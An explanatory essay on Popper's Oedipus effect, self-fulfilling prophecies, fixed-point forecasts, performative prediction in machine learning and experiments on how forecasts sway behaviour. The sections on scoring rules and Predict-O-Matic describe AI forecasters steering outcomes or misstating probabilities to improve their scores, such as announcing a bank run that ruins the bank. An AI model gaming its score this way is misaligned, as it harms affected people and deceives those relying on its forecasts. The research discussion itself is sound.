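# Popper's Oedipus effect: when predictions change what they predict

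## What Popper meant by the Oedipus effect

The Oedipus effect is the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) named it after the Greek legend in which an oracle foretells that a king's son, Oedipus, will kill his father. The king abandons the infant to escape the prophecy. Oedipus grows up elsewhere and, as a man, kills a stranger in a fight without knowing that the stranger is his father. In *A Miséria do Historicismo* (1980), the Portuguese translation of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper calls the killing a direct result of the prophecy, because the prophecy had led the king to abandon his son. Without it, Oedipus would presumably have grown up at home and known the man he was fighting.

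By the Oedipus effect, Popper means the influence of a prediction on the predicted event or, more generally, the influence of any item of information on the situation it is about, so a rumour or a diagnosis can have one too. The influence can make the event more likely, as in the legend, or less likely. A warning that petrol will run short can lead drivers to fill their tanks and so cause the shortage. A warning that a river will flood a town can lead the town to raise its dykes and so prevent the flood. The flood warning is a self-defeating forecast, meaning that publishing it makes the forecast event less likely. Neither warning has any effect if nobody hears it, so it matters whether a prediction is public or private, meaning unknown to the people it concerns.

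### The share-price argument

Popper introduces the effect in an argument about the limits of social science. He imagines a social science advanced enough to forecast every kind of social event exactly. Someone could then draw up a calendar of coming events, as astronomers do for eclipses. The calendar would not stay secret for long, because anyone with the same science could in principle work it out. People who knew it would act on it, and their actions would upset the forecasts.

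Popper uses share prices as an example. If a calendar of future social events showed certain shares rising for three days and then falling, everyone connected with the market would sell on the third day, before the predicted fall. Their selling would push the price down that day and make the forecast false. Popper concludes that an exact and detailed calendar of social events contradicts itself, so exact and detailed scientific prediction of social events is impossible.

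The share example is convincing as an account of one forecast, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The price still rises and then falls, only a day early, so the example counts against exact forecasts but not rough ones. A forecaster who knew how shareholders react could also allow for their reaction before publishing. She would need the response function, the rule that gives the outcome of publishing each possible forecast, and she would look for a fixed point, a forecast that equals the outcome its own publication produces. The example doesn't rule out a fixed point, and mathematical work in the 1950s proved that one exists under certain conditions.

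### The historicists' case and Popper's answer

Popper makes the share-price argument on behalf of the historicists, not as a statement of his own position. Historicism is his name for the view that the main aim of social science is to predict the course of history by finding the laws or trends beneath it, and Marx is one of his leading examples. The argument appears in the first half of the book, where Popper builds up the historicists' case before attacking it. He wanted a position worth attacking, and he admits in the introduction that he supplied the historicists with arguments which, as far as he knew, they had never made themselves.

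The historicist also makes an argument about objectivity. In physics, every observation involves an exchange of energy between the observer and the thing observed, but the resulting uncertainty is usually negligible. In social science, the historicist argues, the disturbance can be large, because a prediction is itself a social event and may interact with others, including the one it predicts. At one extreme the prediction causes the event, and at the other it prevents it. In the second case, a social scientist who fails to make the prediction, deliberately or through carelessness, may cause the event.

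Social scientists will sooner or later notice that they have this power. One of them may predict something because he expects the prediction to bring it about, or deny that something is coming and so prevent it. His predictions then come true because he has moved the outcome towards the forecast instead of learning more about the world, and he may have moved it towards whatever he wanted. The historicist concludes that the influence of social scientists' pronouncements destroys their objectivity. Popper asks whether this leads to an extreme relativism, on which truth has no place in social science and only political success counts. He wrote the line about objectivity to state his opponents' view, though writers often quote it as his own.

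In Popper's account, historicists argue that the Oedipus effect defeats short-term social forecasts but not the long-term predictions of history that they want to make. Short-term forecasts concern details and are useless if they get the details wrong. Long-term forecasts of large events can be vague, because their importance makes up for the vagueness. If astronomy can predict eclipses, historicists see no reason why sociology could not predict revolutions, with some error about the date.

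Popper himself suggests the name and definition of the Oedipus effect, and he agrees that prediction is one of the tasks of science. But he denies that the effect means the social sciences need a special method. He replies to the point about inexactness that physics has the same problem outside the laboratory. Physicists predict well when they can isolate an experiment from outside disturbance, or when a system is naturally isolated, as the solar system is, but they cannot predict the precise course of a thunderstorm or a fire.

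Popper answers that scientific objectivity depends on public institutions that let rival hypotheses compete and let critics attack them. It has never depended on the impartiality of individual scientists, since natural scientists have prejudices too. He also argues that social scientists are not alone in knowing that their work will affect society, because an engineer who invents a new aircraft or rocket knows this too.

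The point about institutions is a good one, because a rival can point out when a forecaster is steering events. The other replies seem to miss what is distinctive about the Oedipus effect, which is that the prediction changes what it predicts, as when a share forecast alters the share's price. Thunderstorms are hard to predict, but they do not respond to forecasts, and a rocket may transform society without changing the laws of motion. *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a paper from the philosophy department of the State University of São Paulo, similarly argues that once Popper had admitted the effect in the human sciences, he could not reconcile it with the principle that all the sciences form a unity.

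Popper could have drawn a better reply from his own account of explanation, in which a scientist deduces an event from general laws and initial conditions. For example, a thread that can bear one kilogram breaks because somebody has hung two kilograms from it. The publication of a forecast could count as one more initial condition, which would preserve a single method for all the sciences. This reply would also lead back to the question of whether any forecast would stay true once published, which Popper does not address.

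Popper distinguishes two kinds of prediction that the effect touches differently. One is prophecy, such as a warning that a typhoon is coming. The other is technological prediction, such as a statement that a shelter must have concrete buttresses on its north side to withstand a typhoon. A technological prediction is close to what forecasters now call a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if somebody does or does not take a stated action. Acting on it does not falsify it, because the action is already one of its conditions. People can't falsify the typhoon warning either, because nobody can stop a typhoon. But they could falsify a forecast of the number of deaths by acting on it.

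### Popper's own refutation, and a change of mind

In the 1957 preface, Popper used a different argument to refute historicism outright. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history, and a science of history that aims to do so cannot succeed. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* quotes his English wording, in which such prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons".

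The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Popper finds this premise convincing even without a proof, because if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. He also says he can prove that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. It gets the answer only after the event, when the prediction has become a report. The same holds for a whole society of predictors.

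This argument applies even to forecasts that are never published. The share forecast would have come true if its maker had kept it secret, but a secret forecast of twenty-first-century history made in 1900 would still have gone wrong, because its maker could not have known what physicists and biologists would find. The two arguments are therefore independent, and showing that a public forecast can come true does not answer Popper's preface. The preface also allows ordinary social prediction, such as economists testing a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

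The two arguments do share a history. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper (1976) recalls that he once thought the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He gave up the idea because in biology too, "even in molecular biology", expectations often help to bring about what has been expected. He gives no example there. One example is the placebo response, in which a patient feels less pain because he believes he has had a painkiller, but this involves a person with beliefs, and it is harder to see what an expectation would be in a molecule.

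Popper says that his refutation of the supposed dividing line grew into a paper on indeterminism in physics. The paper, published in 1950, contained his first version of the argument about predicting one's own future knowledge. He must therefore have changed his mind before the 1957 book appeared, even though he described the change only in the autobiography. The two ideas are probably connected because a machine that tries to predict its own results is part of what it is predicting.

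In the same passage, Popper says he also chose the name partly as a dig at the psychoanalysts. Oedipus was a central figure for them, yet he thought they had been "strangely blind" to the effect. Freud himself had admitted that analysts' theories often coloured their patients' dreams. An analyst who then takes such a dream as evidence for the theory is counting his own influence as confirmation. This case involves no specific prediction, which is presumably why Popper defined the effect in terms of information in general.

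### Morgenstern, Merton and the bank run

Oskar Morgenstern saw before Popper that a forecast can undo itself. A Viennese economist and later one of the founders of game theory, he argued in his book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that forecasting the economy was impossible in principle. Once a forecast is public, businesses change their plans because of it, and the economy no longer develops as the forecaster expected. If the forecaster corrects for their reaction, businesses will react to the new forecast too. This argument goes further than the share-price one because it also tries to rule out correcting the forecast. Morgenstern held it as his own view, whereas Popper presented his version on behalf of his opponents.

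The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the two directions of influence separately. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011), he wrote of the "suicidal prophecy", or self-defeating forecast, in 1936 and coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. A suicidal prophecy is a belief that leads to behaviour which makes the belief untrue. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false view of a situation that calls forth "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true".

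Merton's example was an invented bank run. One depositor comes to believe that a sound bank is insolvent and takes out his money. A second sees this, draws the same conclusion and does the same. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to believe the bank is failing, and it eventually does fail because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. The bank would have survived if the depositors had believed it was sound. Finding out how many real bank failures follow this pattern would require data.

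Biggs turns Merton's idea into two criteria. First, the belief must cause its own truth. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches her better, which makes her do well. Second, at least some of those involved must mistake the causal order, thinking in this case that the teacher merely recognised a gift the pupil already had. To test the first criterion, Biggs asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. He applies this test to Merton's own main application, racial discrimination in the United States. Merton held that white Americans denied black Americans a proper education because they believed them intellectually inferior, and so produced the poor results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more an excuse for hatred and fear. If so, changing it would not have given black Americans a proper education,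 and the case fails the test.

The second criterion excludes conventions. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know that this is the only reason.

Biggs lists the Oedipus effect among the names under which later writers "rediscovered or renamed" Merton's concept, but Popper's term may be older than Merton's. Biggs dates it to Popper's 1957 book, most of which had appeared as articles in the journal *Economica* in 1944 and 1945, before Merton coined his phrase. Popper revised and added to the text for the book, so the term may not have appeared in the articles. In his autobiography, however, he writes about his arrival in London in 1946 and says that he "had called" the influence of predictions the Oedipus effect. He was recalling this some twenty years afterwards, so the earlier date is likely but not certain.

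A more serious problem is that "Oedipus effect" and "self-fulfilling prophecy" do not mean the same thing. The share forecast, Popper's main example, fails both of Biggs's criteria for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it makes itself false and the people who sell on the third day understand what they are doing. A social scientist who predicts an event in order to bring it about meets the first criterion but need not meet the second, since he knows the causal order and his listeners may know it too. Popper's definition covers both cases. It also covers every self-fulfilling prophecy that starts from a prediction or other information, but many Oedipus effects are not self-fulfilling prophecies.

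Popper's definition is so broad that its clause about any item of information comes fairly close to the truism that beliefs have consequences, which Biggs wants to keep separate from his own concept. The clause differs from the truism because it requires the information to affect the very situation it describes. Even so, the term "Oedipus effect" does not specify the direction or size of the influence.

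The legend fits Biggs's definition better than Popper's. The king's belief in the prophecy leads him to act in a way that makes it come true, and the characters think the oracle foresaw a fate that was already fixed. In his autobiography, Popper explains the name by the oracle's part in "the fulfilment of its prophecy". Anyone who knows only the name will think of fulfilment, which probably explains why the term came to be treated as a synonym for Merton's term.

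## Whether a published forecast can still come true

In 1954 three social scientists gave reason to doubt Morgenstern's thesis that no published economic forecast could be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. They proved that at least one correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within a bounded range, as a vote share stays between 0% and 100%, and is a continuous function of the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. In symbols, some forecast p satisfies p = R(p), where R(p) is the outcome when p is published.

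*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows with a simple drawing that some forecast of a single quantity can be published and still come true, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve R shows the outcome that follows each published forecast. At the left edge the forecast is 0% and the outcome can't be lower, so R starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100% and the outcome can't be higher, so R ends on or below it. Because R has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point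 theorem, a result in topology.

### Fixed points in an election

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and some voters like to join the leader. Let R(p) = 0.55 + 0.2(p − 0.5) be her share after a pollster publishes a forecast of p, so each point above 50% in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to her share. If the pollster publishes 55%, she gets 56%. If he publishes 56% instead, she gets 56.2%, and if he publishes 56.2%, she gets 56.24%. Each correction is a fifth of the one before, and the forecasts approach the fixed point of 56.25%, where the published forecast matches the result.

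If voters help the trailing side instead, the sign changes and R(p) = 0.55 − 0.2(p − 0.5). Publishing 55% now yields 54%, publishing 54% yields 54.2%, and publishing 54.2% yields 54.16%. The values alternate above and below a limit of about 54.2% as they converge on it.

Successive corrections settle only because voters react mildly. If each point the forecast put the candidate above 50% lowered the candidate's vote by 1.5 points, there would still be a fixed point, at 52%. But publishing 55% would yield 47.5%, and publishing 47.5% would yield 58.75%, so each correction would land further from 52%. The pollster would have to solve for the fixed point instead of repeatedly correcting the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani insisted on this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, who had taken their theorem to depend on a converging series of corrections.

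Solving the equation requires knowing R, which takes a lot of information. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must even know how far people will believe her, because a half-believed forecast has a different fixed point from a fully believed one. A correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone ever finding it.

In his own model, the problem is less severe in some situations than in others. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, without knowing how much people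 believe her. When everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on her credibility. If they believe her fully, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private one was possible.

### Forecasts with no fixed point

The theorem fails without continuity. If an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%, no published forecast can match the resulting probability, because any forecast below 50% makes the event certain and any other forecast prevents it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example of this, in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak.

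The sharp threshold causes the problem. If officials instead became gradually more likely to act as the forecast rose, so that a forecast of p gave the outbreak a probability of 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Vote shares also jump, since nobody can cast half a vote, but those jumps are negligible unless a slight change in the forecast moves many voters at once. It is hard to determine from theory how often real responses jump. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases, though only "conceptually".

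In Popper's share example, suppose that whenever a forecaster announces a peak, holders sell a day before the predicted fall. If the forecaster moves the peak from the third day to the second, they sell a day earlier again. But nobody can sell before today, so a forecast that the price will fall at once can come true. This forecast is much less interesting than the original, and it describes a market that the forecast itself has changed, but it is not self-contradictory.

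### Models that change their own data

The 1954 theorem concerns a central forecast of one or a few outcomes, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each of many people, such as whether each applicant for a bank loan will default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which such a model changes what it predicts. Applicants with a high predicted risk may have to pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and applicants may also change their payment habits to lower their predicted risk. Ordinary training ignores both effects because it assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the bank uses.

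Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* and so began the branch of machine learning named after the paper. Their main tool is the distribution map, which gives the data that would result from each model the bank might use. It corresponds to the response function for a single forecast.

A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces. It is *optimal* if its average error on its own data is lower than any other model's average error on that other model's own data. The two are equivalent in ordinary machine learning, but when predictions change the data, a stable model can be far from optimal. The bank can check for stability by fitting a new model to its current data and seeing whether it has a lower error than the old one. To check for optimality, it would have to know how customers would behave under models it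 has never tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model helps to produce never give a reason to change it.

Many firms deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model, use it, collect the new data, fit another and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
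- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best ones for given data (its "strong convexity").
- β measures how much a change in the data can change the slope of the error, and so the adjustment that training makes.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is below 1. In the pollster's case, the model is a single number. If he minimises squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε, the steepness of the voters' response, is below 1. This holds for a steepness of 0.2 but not for 1.5.

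The condition on curvature matters because retraining can fail to converge if γ is zero, however little the data respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a looser bound for cases in which only part of the data depends on the model. The bound on ε becomes γ/((1 − α)β), where α is zero in the original setting and rises as the dependence weakens. At α = 0.5, the data can be twice as sensitive as in the original setting.

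Finding an optimal model is harder. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions under which a model's error on its own data is a convex function of its parameters, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The conditions are that ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and that a further assumption about how the data shift holds.

### Calibrated but worthless forecasts

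All these results require the response to a forecast to be smooth, but real responses often aren't. For example, a school counsellor may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find calibrated forecasts whatever the response, smooth or not. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

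Randomising can help a forecaster even when an event happens only if her forecast is below 50%. She tosses a coin to choose between publishing 49.9% and 50%. The event always follows the first forecast and never the second, so it happens half the time, as forecasts of about 50% imply. Anyone who looked at the 49.9% forecasts alone would see that they were badly wrong, so her success depends on checks that treat nearly identical forecasts alike. Her coin toss also determines whether the event happens.

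A forecaster doesn't need to know the response function in advance. She forecasts over many rounds and keeps a running tally of her past errors, giving most weight to cases like the current one. In each round she looks for a forecast at which the tally is zero, so that no outcome can push the accumulated error further in the direction it already leans. If there is none, she publishes 0% or 100%, whichever will work against the past errors. Afterwards she can make a new forecast by using the rule from a past round picked at random. The argument is again that a continuous curve must cross a line, but the curve is now her tally, which she can make continuous, unlike the public's response. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. This answers much of Palacio-Vera's worry about what forecasters must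 know, but only for repeated forecasts under the same response, so it offers little help with predicting a single revolution.

Perdomo also warns that calibrated forecasts may be worthless. Suppose that R(p) = p, so that an event's chance is whatever the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.09 for 90%, and zero for 0% or 100%. A forecaster who always announces 50% is therefore calibrated, but makes every event as uncertain as a coin toss and has the largest possible expected error.

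In Perdomo's example, requiring calibration makes the forecasts much less accurate. The event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated only by randomising between forecasts close to 50%, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be slightly miscalibrated but would reduce the error to 0.01.

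### Paying for accuracy

By the same arithmetic, a forecaster paid only for accuracy should announce 0% or 100% when R(p) = p. She would be paid the same for either, even if the event were a famine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call moving the outcome like this *steering*. They split a new model's error into its error on the current data, which learning reduces, and the change in error from shifting the data, which steering exploits.

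Economists and statisticians usually score forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting her true beliefs. These rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when it does, they can reward an inaccurate forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and publishing a forecast moves the chance 40% of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 60% would come true. But under a common rule based on squared error, Chan's formula gives 80% as the forecast with the best expected score, and publishing it raises the event's chance to 68%. The forecaster's expected squared error is 0.232, compared with 0.240 for a forecast of 60%, even though she has changed the event's chance and overstated the new chance by twelve points.

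Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never matches the probabilities it produces, unless it is at an extreme. They also simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes. The highest-scoring forecast lay an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. The response functions were artificial, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

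In one example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and publishing the forecast changes that probability. The response function, which gives the probability of a run after each possible forecast, has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the forecast matches the resulting probability. However, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100%. A run then follows with a probability of 94.6%, and the expected error is 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, with an expected error of 0.078. A system that maximised its score would therefore announce the run and very probably ruin the bank, although a low forecast would very probably have left it standing.

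### Predict-O-Matic and the proposed remedies

A human forecaster may see this opportunity and take it, but it is less obvious that a machine trained only to predict would. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski) imagines such a machine and raises the worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) offered money for a good argument that it would. He expected the machine to treat itself as one more object in the world, with no special knowledge that the prediction it was working out was its own. It would then have no reason to look for predictions that fulfil themselves.

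Commenters replied that training might favour such predictions anyway. If a machine's predictions affect the data used to score it, training will tend to keep whatever produces predictions that come true. One commenter imagined a user who often does what the machine predicts. The user becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and the two drift towards an unintended fixed point. This selection argument seems right to me, but it applies only when the predictions affect the scoring data. A machine trained on a fixed historical record and then left unchanged gets no reward for influencing anybody.

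One remedy is therefore to keep the outcome fixed while the machine learns to predict it, as retraining does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this leads to fixed points without favouring any of them for its score. The starting forecast determines which one the machine reaches. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10% from any forecast below 60% and to 90% from any forecast above it, so a run can still happen even though the machine is not rewarded for causing one.

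Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously, so an error near 67% may be penalized vastly more than the same error near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule can bring the forecast this close. Chan proposes flat pay with a penalty for forecasts that fail an audit. That could work for people on a salary, but the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on a machine.

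Another proposal is to ask the machine about a world in which nobody reads its answer. One commenter on the Predict-O-Matic suggested asking how people without access to such a machine might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The answer is in effect a private prediction, so the machine can't make it more accurate by influencing events. But the answer also doesn't predict what will happen once someone has read it.

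Conditional forecasts come closer to what a decision-maker needs. In the Covid-19 case, Boeken and colleagues replace the single forecast with two, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both are correct whatever officials decide, provided the forecast affects infections only through that decision. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the forecaster must add their behaviour to the conditions.

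Paying forecasters for accuracy can reward lying. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment, whose results are harder to predict, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she claims that the first works only 20% of the time but forecasts the second honestly, the doctor picks the second, and the forecaster's expected error falls to about 0.19. The doctor never tries the first treatment, so her false forecast is never tested.

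Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around this problem. The first is to subtract from the forecaster's error an estimate of the part that no forecast could have avoided, so that she gains nothing by choosing easy cases. This requires at least two observed results for every option the decision-maker uses. The second is to pay her mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small for her to earn more from a worse decision, so whoever sets it must know the smallest difference in value between any two options. The forecaster then cares whether the patient recovers, but only because someone has already decided which outcomes are good and tied her pay to them.

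## How strongly predictions act, as measured

When a forecast comes true, the forecaster may have foreseen the event or helped to cause it, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give a medical example in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die, so her doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and she dies. The hospital's records then show a correct prediction, just as they would if no treatment could have saved her. Failed forecasts are equally ambiguous. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and extra follow-up care keeps him well, the prediction looks like a mistake.

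To measure a prediction's influence, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. This is hard because, as Biggs points out, even the people involved often can't tell whether a belief created the facts or followed them.

### What a fulfilled forecast is worth as evidence

Social scientists often test a theory by checking its predictions. Suppose one theory gives an event a 90% chance, a rival theory gives it 30%, and a researcher thinks the theories equally likely. The event is three times as likely under the first theory, so if it happens, her confidence in that theory should rise from 50% to 75%. But suppose publishing the prediction made the event 90% likely whichever theory is true. The event is then no evidence for either theory, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

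*A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) shows that publishing a prediction can also make its outcome count against the theory behind it, or support that theory more strongly. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, choosing between candidates X and Y. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If she keeps the prediction to herself, each voter tosses a coin to decide. The table shows the effect of announcing the prediction when she starts with 50% confidence in her theory.

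| Effect of the announcement | Chance that X wins if the theory is true | Chance that X wins if it is false | Confidence in the theory after X wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| B votes for X | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| A reveals her vote, and B and C vote for X if she doesn't | 75% | 100% | 43% |
| A reveals her vote, and B and C vote for X if she does | 100% | 25% | 80% |

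All three announcements make a win for X more likely, but they change its value as evidence in different ways. To judge that value, the analyst has to know both that the prediction helped to fulfil itself and how people would have reacted if her theory had been false.

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, replies that this is a technical problem, not a flaw in the methods of social science, because a prediction's influence is a statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove. This works in the example of the two theories, where a researcher who knew that publication had fixed the chance at 90% would leave her confidence at 50%. But she would first have to know the size of the influence. Kopec also expects models to improve once researchers know how publication changes the evidence, so he and Cejka mainly disagree about how hard that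 is to find out.

Records alone can't always show how strongly a prediction affects its outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider systems such as a bank's credit model, which gives the same score to every applicant with the same history. The bank can't compare applicants who have the same history but different scores, so even complete records of scores and repayments can't in general separate the effect of the score from the effect of the history. Adding some randomness to the scores makes it possible to separate them. It is also possible where the system issues only a few distinct predictions, because people with nearly the same history can then receive different ones.

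Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, compares a theory's predictions before and after people come to believe the theory, and calls their response "reactivity". He does this to avoid asking what would have happened without the prediction, because nobody can verify the answer. In his main example, an economist's theory predicts wheat prices correctly while only she knows it. Growers then read it, expect a low price and plant less wheat, and the price rises. The theory is self-defeating because its earlier predictions were true and the growers' reaction made the later one false.

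Past predictions are easier to check than imaginary ones, but Harel's definition requires the growers' reaction to have been sufficient to falsify the prediction. Because a drought in the second year would also have raised the price, somebody must still judge what the price would have been if the growers had planted as usual. The comparison also needs a theory that makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, which rules out most forecasts of a single revolution or war.

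Harel's concept is narrower than the Oedipus effect because it requires people to believe the prediction. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Newspapers report the prediction because they think it will interest readers, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Harel excludes this case, which Popper's definition includes.

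### Planting a belief

Experimenters can test whether a belief influences an outcome or merely anticipates it by choosing at random who will hold the belief. In pain research, they give some patients a placebo and leave others untreated, since some pain fades by itself. According to a review of ordinary clinical trials that Biggs cites, placebos reduced pain by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between patients. In experiments where researchers told subjects they were getting an effective painkiller, the reduction was 0.85 standard deviations. Patients in ordinary trials know they may be getting a placebo, so the difference suggests that firmer belief has a larger effect, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

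Researchers have told teachers that certain pupils had unusually high potential, when in fact the pupils were chosen at random. Under the best conditions, when teachers were told at the start of the school year, these pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on IQ tests. About 63% of them scored above the comparison group's median, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. Biggs treats experimental results as minimums because subjects often suspect a trick. That is plausible for the ordinary placebo trials but less so for the 0.32 figure, which comes from the conditions that favoured the effect most.

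The sociologists Salganik and Watts tested how long a false belief can sustain itself. They set up a website where people could listen to and download real songs, and see how many times each had been downloaded. Partway through, they reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Songs falsely ranked high were then downloaded more, and songs falsely ranked low were downloaded less. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up. False information about popularity strongly affected what people chose, but it didn't permanently override their own taste.

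These experiments test expectations, not published forecasts. A teacher may act on her belief about a pupil every day for a year, whereas a reader may see an election forecast only once, next to a rival forecast, when she has already decided to vote.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, ran experiments on election forecasts like those news organisations publish. They compared two ways of presenting the same polls, a candidate's expected vote share and her chance of winning, which can look very different. In their hypothetical Senate race, a projected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of victory. They showed one or both kinds of projection to 4,151 Americans. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average. People who saw the 87% chance expected her to get 64.6%, which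 would be a landslide.

Someone who expects a landslide may not bother to vote. To test this, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game for real money. Players started with $15. In each of five rounds, they could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast with a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. A chance of winning 20 percentage points above or below 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points above or below 50% lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

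The vote share had no detectable effect, but the game showed only shares between 40% and 60%, so this is weak evidence that vote shares don't matter. The estimated effect per percentage point was nearly as large as that of the chance of winning, but much less certain.

Lower turnout can make a forecast of the winner fail only if one side loses more voters than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether a player's team was ahead or behind. A forecast would therefore hurt the leader only if her supporters were more likely than her opponent's to see it or be swayed by it. Westwood and colleagues suggest that this may have happened to Hillary Clinton in 2016, when forecasts gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning. The forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences, and in the survey experiment the forecasts increased people's certainty most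 when their preferred candidate was ahead.

The effect could have been large enough to change the result in close states. If a forecast kept 3.4% of Clinton's voters at home and none of Trump's, it would turn an exact tie into a loss by about 1.7 points. Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points and Michigan by 0.2. But this calculation assumes that the game resembled a real election and that only Clinton's voters stayed home because of the forecasts.

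In a blog post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman reviews the dispute that followed. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the survey had found people underconfident, not overconfident. People who saw the 87% chance did underestimate it, rating the candidate's chance at only 69.9% on average. But people who saw the equivalent vote share rated it lower, at 59.6%. For turnout, the comparison between the two formats is what matters, and the probability forecast made people more confident than the vote share did.

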